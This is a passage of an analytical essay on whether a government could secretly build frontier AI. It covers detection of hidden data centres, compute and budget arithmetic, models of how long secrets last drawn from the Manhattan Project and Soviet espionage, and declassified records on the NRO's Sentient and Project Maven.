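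An investigator with a utility's records could also search for large customers whose electricity use barely changes, because a data centre runs at a nearly constant load while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. There wouldn't be many above 10 MW to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, although it probably missed some. However, cryptocurrency mines look much the same in the records, so a secret laboratory could pretend to be one. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and the largest take up to 500 MW.

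### Mines, factories and the seabed

People who imagine a hidden AI often put it underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, delivered by cable from the shore, and 75 to 100 steel pods spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Seawater would cool it. In most open coastal water, the surface warming from a cluster 35 metres down would be indistinguishable from natural variations in temperature. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make a similar sound.

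Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour. Technicians often fix these faults by unplugging and replugging a connector or cleaning dust off a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Microsoft kept 864 servers under the sea off Orkney for two years and less than 1% failed, but those stayed broken until the pod came up.

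Construction would also attract attention. The world has around 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cables. Analysts can track these ships by satellite and radio transponder. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could do all this if it cared only about concealment, but that other hiding places would be much easier.

A disused mine keeps the chips within reach of technicians, and the builders can pass off their digging as mining. But the site still has to draw as much power as a small city and release the same amount of heat, so its vents and power supply could reveal it. An ordinary-looking factory may be better. Factories receive crates and employ people, and some need cooling towers and a steady supply of electricity. For 10,000 to 100,000 chips, an industrial disguise is probably the best way to hide from a satellite. It would help much less with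 a million chips, which would need around a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor.

### When the government owns the land

Most studies of detection are about a foreign inspector checking whether a country has broken a treaty. Some of the methods work less well for people who suspect their own government.

The government could ask a utility to keep its records private, or build a power station inside the fence. It could avoid some of the local paperwork that Epoch relies on, although the NRO's headquarters became public through such paperwork. It could also close the airspace over a military base, which would prevent flights like the one in 2025 over xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. That flight showed 35 gas turbines, when xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary ones. Local residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines.

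Satellites could still photograph the base. The government might persuade an American company to withhold its pictures, but Epoch also buys them from Airbus. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free ones sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Foreign intelligence services would be looking too, with better equipment, though they might not publish what they found.

A more serious problem is that a government can openly build a data centre on its own land and keep secret what it runs. The US national laboratories already have large clusters of AI chips for supercomputing and machine learning. Satellite images show roughly how much power such a site can use, but not what software it runs. Outsiders could therefore notice a data centre on secure land once it reaches the 10 MW line, but they would need other evidence to show that it held a secret AI.

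Even so, a government would find it harder to explain a larger site. A cluster of 20,000 or 30,000 chips could plausibly pass as ordinary defence or scientific computing. One with 100,000 would draw 80 to 200 MW, more than some sites on Epoch's list, and reporters would want to know what it was for. A single site with a million would be about as powerful as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the most powerful data centre Epoch knows of. The government could divide the million chips among ten bases, which would suit research because most experiments need only a small part of a cluster, but it would then have to explain ten large construction projects.

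### How much computing a secret model would take

A simple calculation shows what a hidden cluster could do. Suppose the laboratory wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The time it needs is

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. With 100,000 H100s it is 29 days. These figures use the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, so at the same 40% the times would be roughly 146 and 15 days.

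A hidden cluster could therefore hold one frontier-size run. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within 10²⁶ operations, which makes such a run easier still to hide. backslashN also quoted the remark that many used "considerably less", and added that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said the company now wants regulation of large developers to start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 290 days, in a building that would look like a hotel from above.

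McCandlish also said that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A secret laboratory couldn't assume it would match that efficiency, and would need a great many experiments to learn how.

Companies use far more computing power on experiments than on the final training run. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments, and that research took about half of the company's computing in 2025. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's fleet at that date, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could have performed 10²⁶ operations in one to two and a half days. Yet the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Serving customers accounts for some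 of that spending, but the final training runs can only be a small part of the rest.

If a secret laboratory wanted to make discoveries as fast as OpenAI, it might need most of the million chips that were unaccounted for at the end of 2025. It could perhaps manage with fewer, because OpenAI's researchers also work on consumer products that an intelligence agency wouldn't want, and a laboratory with a single goal might waste less. With a tenth as many chips, about 87,000, it would be in the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out, but it would have to match OpenAI's pace with a tenth as many experiments.

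The chip count is therefore evidence against a secret programme on the scale of a leading company, but not overwhelming evidence, because the chips could be rented or wrongly attributed. A reasonable guess is that a count this complete is about a third as likely if such a programme exists as if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of one to three. For a programme with 20,000 chips the ratio is close to one, so the count is almost no evidence either way.

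### Making up for worse methods

A laboratory that knows less than the companies can compensate with more chips, but the number it needs rises quickly as the gap in knowledge grows. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. According to Epoch AI, the approach places many models on one scale of capability, compares their scores with the computing used to train them, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

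A team whose methods are one year behind therefore needs six times as much computing to match a company's model. A team two years behind needs 6 × 6 = 36 times as much, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁶.

| Cluster | Power needed | 10²⁶ operations | Same model with methods two years old | How it would look from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | 8 years | 285 years | Like many hotels and hospitals |
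| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | 290 days | 29 years | Recognisable as a data centre unless disguised |
| 100,000 H100s | 80–200 MW | 29 days | 2.9 years | Difficult to hide and awkward to explain |
| 1,000,000 H100s | About 1 gigawatt | 3 days | 104 days | Among the largest data centres in the world |

Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve all of these times, but the clusters that are easy to hide would still be useless to a team two years behind.

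The sixfold figure is an average with a wide margin of error. If methods improved only threefold a year, the penalty for being two years behind would be ninefold, and 100,000 H100s could make up for it in about nine months. If they improved tenfold a year, the penalty would be a hundredfold, and the same chips would need eight years. Two years is also a pessimistic assumption for a laboratory that can read published research and hire people who have worked at the companies.

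Better methods would help a secret laboratory just as much. If its researchers were two years *ahead*, they could match a 10²⁶ model with 10,000 H100s in about eight days, in a building that would go unnoticed if they disguised it well. Counting chips can't rule this out. It can only show that they would have had to find two years' worth of improvements with far less equipment than their competitors, and the companies find such improvements by running enormous numbers of experiments.

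### If the government has the companies' methods

A government might not need to make the discoveries itself, because it could get a company's methods through a partnership, recruitment, legal pressure or theft. It would then avoid both the experiments and the 36-fold penalty, and a cluster of 10,000 to 30,000 chips could reproduce a frontier model within a year. If it obtained the finished model, it wouldn't have to train anything. Physical evidence is almost no help in detecting a secret of this kind.

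But copying a company's methods would give a government only roughly what the company has, so it would need more computing power to get ahead. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days using 16-bit numbers. That would put the government ahead of a company model trained with 10²⁶ operations by the equivalent of about eight months of progress in methods, or 13 months if it used 8-bit numbers. Against xAI's Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the cluster would give no lead with 16-bit numbers and a lead of about two months with 8-bit ones. For a two-year lead over the 10²⁶ model, the government would need a million H100s for 104 days, which is roughly all the chips unaccounted for at the end of 2025.

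These limits will loosen if training methods keep improving. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10,000 H100s for 290 days will, in a year, take about 1,700 for the same time, well below the size Clymer's classifier could find. McCandlish expects methods to improve faster as AI does more of the research. A satellite search that could have found a frontier training cluster in 2026 may miss one in 2028.

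## Checking people, money and the durability of secrets

A cluster that satellites miss still needs staff and money. Judging whether it could stay secret requires knowing how many people held the secret, what each of them knew and how long they had to keep quiet. Without those details, it is of little use to argue, as sceptics usually do, that somebody would have talked, or to reply, as believers do, that the United States built the atomic bomb in secret with more than 100,000 workers.

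### A formula for how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes mainly wanted to test claims that NASA had faked the Moon landings or that drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, but the formula could apply to any secret:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years. N is the number of people keeping it, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all N people keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one gives it away is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses that figure as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at random moments. The chance of no such event in t years is exp(−rate × t),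 so L is 1 − exp(−rate × t).

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals, assumed that each had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated p from that. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, after about six years, when the agency had some 30,000 staff. That gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure, with 6,700 staff and 25 years. The third scandal, over bad science at the FBI's forensic laboratory, involved about 500 staff and six years, and gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to give conspiracies the best chance of staying secret.

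If each person has a 4-in-a-million chance of exposing the secret in a given year (p), a group of 5,000 has a yearly exposure rate of 0.0198. The chance of exposure within five years (L) is then 1 − exp(−0.099), or about 9%. For 100,000 people, the yearly rate is 0.33 and L is about 81%. A group that wanted to keep L below 5% over five years could have up to about 2,500 members.

| Insiders | Exposed within five years, p = 4 in a million | Exposed within five years, p = 245 in a million |
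|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

Five weeks after publication, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an error that affects groups whose size changes. The original paper had multiplied the current year's rate by all the years so far, so the total risk of exposure seemed to fall as the conspirators died. That is impossible, as Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out, because nobody can make a secret secret again. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time:

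L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

Here N(s) is the number of insiders at time s. If that number stays constant, the integral is the rate times t, so the 9% and 81% figures don't change. Grimes (2021) used the corrected version with the same best-case p in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

Even after the correction, Grimes's formula gives a secret that every American knows a 37% chance of lasting a year, because its yearly rate is really a probability and can never exceed 1. Using N × p as the rate avoids this. It raises the chance of exposure for 100,000 people from 81% to 86% and makes almost no difference for 5,000.

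### Why the answer is so uncertain

The value of p is a much bigger problem than the formula. Robbins complained that Grimes had only three data points and guessed the number of people in each. The figure for PRISM counts everyone at the NSA, including janitors. If only 300 people knew about the programme, p would be a hundred times higher.

Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, so the resulting leak rate is per employee rather than per insider. Someone who puts 5,000 insiders into the formula with a p of 4 in a million will therefore probably underestimate the chance of a leak. The FBI laboratory's rate, which comes from a much smaller workplace, may be closer to the true rate for people who know a secret.

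Selection bias works in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could use only scandals that had been exposed, and nobody knows how many others never were. A sample of exposed secrets will make secrets look hard to keep, just as a list of declassified programmes omits those that governments are still hiding.

Grimes also assumes that people leak independently of one another, but colleagues share loyalties and grievances. If nobody ever talked in half of all secret programmes, and people in the other half talked at twice the average rate, the average p would still be 4 in a million. But the chance that a programme with 100,000 insiders is exposed within five years would drop from 81% to 47%, because the extra leakers would all be in programmes that would probably have been exposed anyway.

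The assumption that matters most for secret AI is that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen shows that this wasn't true even in Grimes's own examples. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out. Little changed until Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The doctors at Tuskegee published their results in journals, and nothing happened when a group of black professionals wrote to the New York Times and the Washington Post to denounce the study.

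A person who leaked the existence of a secret AI would have an even harder time being believed, because many people online already claim there is one. Without documents or a demonstration, a real insider would sound much like Budwell. At best, the formula estimates how long it takes somebody to talk, and the public might not believe that person for years.

### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

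The Manhattan Project is a good test because historians now have its personnel records. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that it grew from little more than a theory in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 employees 22 months later. Workers came and went so fast that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, turnover among construction workers averaged 20% a month.

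For the Manhattan Project's 125,000 people over three years, Grimes's formula gives a 69% chance of exposure. Yet most Americans first heard of the project when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. One kept secret doesn't refute a 69% forecast, but the project's records show that the secret lasted even though people talked.

The official history counts more than 1,500 cases in which someone passed classified information to an unauthorised person, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Spread over three years and 100,000 staff, that is 5,000 leaks per million people per year, more than a thousand times Grimes's p. Most were careless talk. Investigators also traced several Southern clergymen's sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

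The worst leak of the Manhattan Project came in March 1944, when the Cleveland Press ran a story by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it in full. Raper named Los Alamos, gave its population as 5,000 to 6,000, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its chief and passed on reports of huge explosions. Local guesses about the site's purpose included chemical weapons and a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, suppressed any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Germans and Japanese don't seem to have done much with the story, if they noticed it.

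Most leaks did little damage because most workers knew so little. The vast majority didn't know what the project was for, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*. One Oak Ridge worker, Bill Wilcox, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and learned only that it was secret. Under the rule of compartmentalisation, the museum says, managers told workers only what they needed to know and let them discuss their jobs only with certain supervisors. Truman didn't learn about the bomb until he became president.

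The main exception was Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings. Wellerstein puts its staff at a couple of thousand. If those 2,000 were the only real insiders, Grimes's formula gives a 2% chance of exposure over three years instead of 69%. The estimate therefore depends far more on how many people are counted as insiders than on the mathematics of the formula.

A secret AI programme could divide its staff in much the same way. The electricians at a data centre don't need to know what the chips are computing, and the people who label training data don't need to know which model will use it. But the researchers who train and test a model, and the people who use it, can see how capable it is. The programme would also have to stay secret for longer than the Manhattan Project did, and without a world war. The official historians credited the wartime workers' silence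 largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. American newspapers also followed a voluntary censorship code.

### What the Soviets knew

The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Spies later passed Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Moscow received the plutonium bomb's design from two separate sources, which reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't an FBI trick. They copied the design for their first test in 1949.

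Groves's security officers listened to phone calls and read the mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). The project's historians, writing in 1944, believed that nobody had passed on any substantial amount of information, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). British and American investigators identified Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, only in 1949, after codebreakers read Soviet cables.

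Even the people running a secret programme may not know who has found out. The Soviet government had no reason to tell the American public what it had learned, and China or Russia might likewise keep quiet about a secret American AI. The public's ignorance would then be very weak evidence of what rival governments knew.

### Flerov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out that there was a secret bomb project without help from spies. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. After joining the armed forces, he kept up with uranium research in his spare moments and noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing it. The biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he concluded that other countries had classified the subject because they were building a bomb, and how he wrote to leading scientists and officials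 in 1941 and 1942 to say so.

In one of the letters, Flerov warned Stalin that if the West got the bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The Soviet official in charge of wartime science later recalled that Flerov's letters were an important reason for starting the Soviet programme. Stalin was also getting reports from his spies, as the Wilson Center notes, so Flerov's deduction wasn't the only cause.

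Flerov was right, but the missing papers were limited evidence. Physicists in the West had begun to censor themselves by 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed. He could infer from their silence that they thought uranium had military uses, but not how much progress anyone had made.

In AI, this version of the test gives false alarms. Companies now withhold their best methods to stop competitors from copying them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, omitted the model's size and training method. Important papers would be missing whether or not any government had a secret laboratory, so their absence is almost no evidence of one.

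### Have AI researchers disappeared?

Staff disappearing from public view is a better sign of secret work than a halt in publishing, because a company that stops publishing its methods usually still lets its staff speak at conferences, post online and list their employer. The most senior staff were easy to find in late 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for measuring how capable a model is. Within days Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave an interview the same week, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

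Everyone would notice if these people disappeared, so the test needs a longer list. An investigator could take the 1,000 researchers who wrote the most-cited AI papers of the past several years and look for each one's latest paper, talk or job. Some would be missing for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, illness or work at an unannounced start-up. If 2% normally drop out of sight, about 20 names would be missing, give or take four or five. An extra 50 missing names would be obvious, but an extra five could be normal variation.

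A government could also recruit people before they were well known. Ted Hall, the other major spy at Los Alamos, was 19, so readers of physics journals would not have noticed his absence. Agencies that hire mathematicians straight from university could build a team that never appears on such a list. Researchers could also keep their company jobs and do classified work on the side.

It would be harder to get years ahead that way. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that good AI research depends on taste, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Young researchers pick it up by working alongside experienced ones, and a spy can't easily steal it. A secret laboratory might manage with a few dozen experienced people and a larger group of talented beginners, but it is hard to see how one staffed only by unknowns could beat the companies by several years. The visible careers of leading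 researchers are therefore decent evidence against a large laboratory with a long lead, but only weak evidence against a small one that starts from a company's methods.

### How many chips a secret budget could buy

The New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion for roughly 720,000 H100s, or about $49,000 per H100, including a share of the building. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost about $500 million and 100,000 about $5 billion. The cost per chip might be somewhat higher at a small site.

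The US government publishes a single total for its intelligence spending and very little about what the money buys. It asked for about $115 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. The Pentagon has classified weapons and research programmes worth tens of billions more, though the two budgets overlap. If an agency spread the cost over four years, the clusters would take these shares of the intelligence budget:

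| Cluster | Total cost | Cost per year | Share of the intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | $0.5 billion | $0.12 billion | 0.1% |
| 100,000 H100s | $5 billion | $1.2 billion | 1% |
| 1,000,000 H100s | $49 billion | $12 billion | 11% |

An agency could easily hide the smallest cluster. The NRO's forgotten $1 billion of 1995 is worth about $2 billion today, enough for about 40,000 chips. The cluster of 100,000 is also feasible, since it would cost perhaps a third as much as the F-117 programme. Paying 500 researchers $1 million each would add $0.5 billion a year, which still leaves the total below 2% of the intelligence budget.

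A project with a million chips would be much harder to conceal. Finding $12 billion a year would mean cutting other programmes, and the officials who lost money would want to know why. The Manhattan Project was about as expensive. Wellerstein gives its cost as $2 billion at the time, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, which is over $40 billion now. But the project's cost was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

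Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is more than six times the entire intelligence budget. Some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but a government still couldn't outspend the companies from its secret budgets.

### How fast the AI companies leak

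The companies' staff are a useful comparison because a secret laboratory would probably hire from the same pool. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

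On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three disputed this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. By the end of the month the Associated Press had published both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), so outsiders knew about the dispute and which organisation it concerned.

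That makes three public disputes in roughly six weeks. Even if there were no others that quarter, the rate would be 12 a year. If the two companies together have about 10,000 staff, p is about 1,200 in a million, about 300 times Grimes's figure. At that rate, a secret known to 500 people would have about a 90% chance of coming out within five years, and one known to 50 people would have about a 25% chance.

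This is an upper estimate, because people were unusually angry in autumn 2026 and because people resign over safety more readily than they reveal a technical secret. The companies do keep some things quiet. For example, METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report drew on examples that the public version left out. Someone who leaks classified information also risks prison, while a company employee who leaks mostly risks a career and some shares.

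But a secret AI might give its staff stronger reasons to talk. Hall spied partly because he didn't want one country to have the bomb to itself, and many AI researchers are openly afraid of what a single government or company could do with a superhuman AI. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also lists belief in open-source software, common among AI scientists, as a possible motive for future spies. An agency could screen out people with such views, but it would then have fewer good researchers to choose from.

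### What size of project could stay hidden

Suppose a secret programme were as large as a leading AI company, with 5,000 people who understood its purpose. The chance of exposure within five years would be 9% at Grimes's low rate and 97% at the FBI laboratory's rate. A reasonable guess is 50%, allowing for leaks that nobody believes. The programme would also need hundreds of experienced researchers, and there might be another 50% chance that somebody would notice they had gone. If these two risks were independent, the programme would have about a 25% chance of escaping both. But a good cover story would reduce both risks, so a likelihood ratio of about one to three against such a programme is safer than one to four.

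The chip count also gave a ratio of one to three, but multiplying the two ratios to get one to nine would overstate the evidence, because a government could avoid detection by both checks in the same way, by working inside a cloud company and using its chips and staff.

A secret known to 100,000 insiders is very unlikely to have lasted five years, at least in peacetime. This is evidence against any hidden deployment in which managers across the economy know what they are installing. It is much weaker evidence against one in which only the supplier knows and everyone else thinks they have bought an ordinary product, as most workers at Oak Ridge thought they had an ordinary war job.

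A team of 300 with 10,000 to 30,000 chips would have between a 0.6% and a 30% chance of exposure within five years, based on the two rates in Grimes's paper. The chips would cost at most about $1.5 billion, and few of the 300 would need to be famous. Such a team could be about as hard to find as GCHQ's handful of cryptographers, though far more expensive. The lack of a convincing leak has a likelihood ratio between 0.7 and 1, so it barely lowers the probability that such a team exists.

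## What classified government AI is known to do

A small secret team could go unnoticed, but the US government has disclosed a good deal about the AI it uses. To check a rumour about a particular system, it helps to find the earliest documents behind it, see what later writers added, and compare the system with what companies could do in the same year. Sentient is a good test case because people who believe in secret AI often mention it, and the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, has declassified some of its papers about it.

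### Where the "artificial brain" came from

The phrase "artificial brain" spread through an article in The Verge in July 2019. The headline described an artificial brain "being developed", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *July 2019 Intelligence News* (2019). A blog reposted the article under the title *The US Military Has Built An Artificial Brain*. Scoles (2019) wrote more cautiously than that title suggests, calling Sentient a tool that "is (or at least aims to be)" able to analyse data of all sorts.

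Other retellings went further. Futurism's *The Military Secretly Built An "Artificial Brain" Called Sentient* said the system could "direct military operations", whereas an NRO paper describes supporting tactical operations with sensor data. Curiosmos, a popular-science site, said the system's independence made it unlike any other AI in existence.

The NRO helped to create this impression. It chose the name Sentient, and its October 2010 request for papers asked for ideas about self-awareness and cognitive processing. Its spokeswoman, Karen Furgerson, told Scoles that "Sentient is a thinking system". The declassified papers, however, use "self-aware" in a modest sense. In the NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019), it describes software that tracks which satellites are available, what they can do and how well they are working, much as an airline's scheduling software tracks its planes.

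### What Sentient does

Traditionally, analysts asked for pictures of particular places, spy satellites took them on a schedule, and other analysts studied the results. The agency could miss events that happened between two scheduled pictures. NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019) describes the new system as automated "tipping and cueing", which means using a hint from one source to point another sensor at the right place.

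The NRO gave no examples of real targets, but the papers contain enough detail to work through an imaginary one. Suppose analysts want to know when a missile unit is about to leave its base. They first list the signs to look for, such as fuel trucks or unusual radio traffic, and the satellites that could detect each of them. The NRO calls the result a mission thread. Talking points from September 2016, which the NRO (2019) later declassified, set out what happens next:

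1. The software takes in images, intercepted signals and other data.
2. It compares them with normal patterns, looks for anything unusual and works out what further information it needs.
3. It chooses the satellites that can best fill the gap and directs them to look.
4. It alerts analysts, who can see on a display why it made its decisions.

The new pictures then go back into the first step. Analysts could open a Sentient account, watch training videos and set up alerts, as with other office software.

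The private satellite firm BlackSky had a system that Scoles called Sentient's "unclassified doppelgänger". When two oil tankers were attacked near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019, BlackSky noticed the ships' drifting beacons and local news reports, and its satellites photographed the tankers while they were still smoking.

### How far it had got

Accounts of Sentient often say the NRO developed it between 2010 and 2016. The agency reached a first research milestone in 2013 but has redacted what it was. In May 2016 its director, Betty Sapp, said "prototypes are driving operations today", according to Breaking Defense's *NRO Confirms SpaceX Launch Buy* (2016). She also expected a future ground system to redirect satellites and learn "before any human sees what's happening". That is the strongest official statement about Sentient's autonomy, but it was a forecast about a larger system that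 Sentient contributed to.

Development of Sentient continued after 2016. The talking points from September 2016 still described a research programme, and in 2019 Furgerson said that Sentient was under development, although it had been due to go live in 2018, according to an online presentation. Emails on The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, show the NRO calling it "R&D" in June 2021. By then it was also in use, and on 6 May 2021 it had picked out an object less than 10 metres across that didn't look like a typical aircraft.

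This detection excited writers on unidentified flying objects. The NRO apparently had a model for finding such objects in images, and an official wrote in the emails that "an external customer" had to ask before anyone could turn it on. That suggests a collection of specialised detectors under human control rather than a system that determines on its own what to look for.

NRO's *SENTIENT Challenge Themes* (2019) is undated, but it mentions an Ebola outbreak and so probably comes from around 2014. The paper describes a hope that machines would screen 99% of what the satellites collected and leave analysts to look at the rest, but says this "has not come to fruition". Analysts were spending nearly 65% of their time struggling with data, and only about 55% of them filed their reports in the main database. The paper held up Google's tracking of flu through search queries as a model. Google stopped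 publishing those estimates in 2015, after they proved badly wrong.

The agency also had to persuade people to use Sentient. One goal of a communications plan from about 2015, declassified with the other papers (NRO, 2019), was to raise analysts' confidence that Sentient could provide relevant information in time. Reluctant users don't prove that a tool is bad, and Sapp said in 2015 that the agency had never had so many requests to demonstrate a capability. But Allen Thomson, a retired CIA analyst who spoke to Scoles, saw no sign that the NRO had achieved its grander aims on a large scale.

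In September 2025 a later NRO director, Chris Scolese, said the agency needed AI to control its satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 and counting satellites* (2025). The fleet had grown from around 50 in 2019, which made the job harder, but his statement is still surprising if an artificial brain had been running the satellites for years, as claimed.

### How outsiders learned about it

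The NRO never hid Sentient's existence very well. It posted the 2010 request for papers itself. Outsiders could also learn some of the agency's research aims from redacted budget books. The secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood asked for one of these books in March 2010, and the NRO (2011) replied 14 months later.

Officials then disclosed more as they tried to win support. Sapp spoke about Sentient at a conference in 2013 and discussed the new ground system in a magazine interview in 2015. SpaceNews' *NRO planning shift to smaller satellites, new ground system* reports that Sapp's deputy described that ground system to a House subcommittee in March 2016. In February 2019 the NRO approved the internal papers for release after a records request. Scoles's article appeared five months later.

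The agency kept back the details that would show how well Sentient works, much as it had with the CORONA satellites.

### The $238 million budget

Some accounts give Sentient a budget of $238 million a year from 2015 to 2017. The figure comes from the biography of Thomas Nix, an Air Force officer who later spoke at conferences. IDGA's *Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Nix* says that he oversaw $238 million a year at the NRO while serving as both chief of the Sentient Operations Branch and technical lead for a separate system that combined different kinds of intelligence. The biography gives no years.

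A second version of the biography gives a reason to doubt the number. Potomac Officers Club's *Lt Col Thomas Nix* repeats the NRO figure and also gives $238 million as the annual budget Nix oversaw in a later job at an Air Force laboratory. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have copied the number into the wrong place.

Even if the figure is right, Sentient could have cost more, because Nix worked in the division that runs the NRO's ground systems, while a different directorate paid for Sentient's research. The most anyone can safely say is that an officer whose duties included Sentient probably managed a budget of about that size at some point.

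Sentient's reported budget of $238 million would buy about 4,900 H100s at the New Carlisle price of $49,000 each, with nothing left for staff or software. Sentient was a substantial programme by government standards, but its reported budget does not suggest a hidden frontier laboratory.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began publicly. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set it up in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The first task was to train software to find and label objects such as vehicles and people in the footage.

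The Pentagon turned to Google for help. Google's role became public in early 2018, after its employees had begun to object. Thousands signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and in June the company said it wouldn't renew the contract. Google's involvement stayed secret for less than a year, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that a government is secretly using a company's engineers.

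Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became Maven's main contractor. Its Maven Smart System combines information from many sensors on one screen and helps officers choose targets. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the Pentagon had used a government version of xAI's Grok in the system during the war with Iran. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

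This capability is alarming, and it shows how much a military can do with AI no more advanced than what the public can use. The speed came from connecting a language model to military sensors, target lists and weapons. The Pentagon built neither Grok nor the software around it.

### The intelligence agencies' language models

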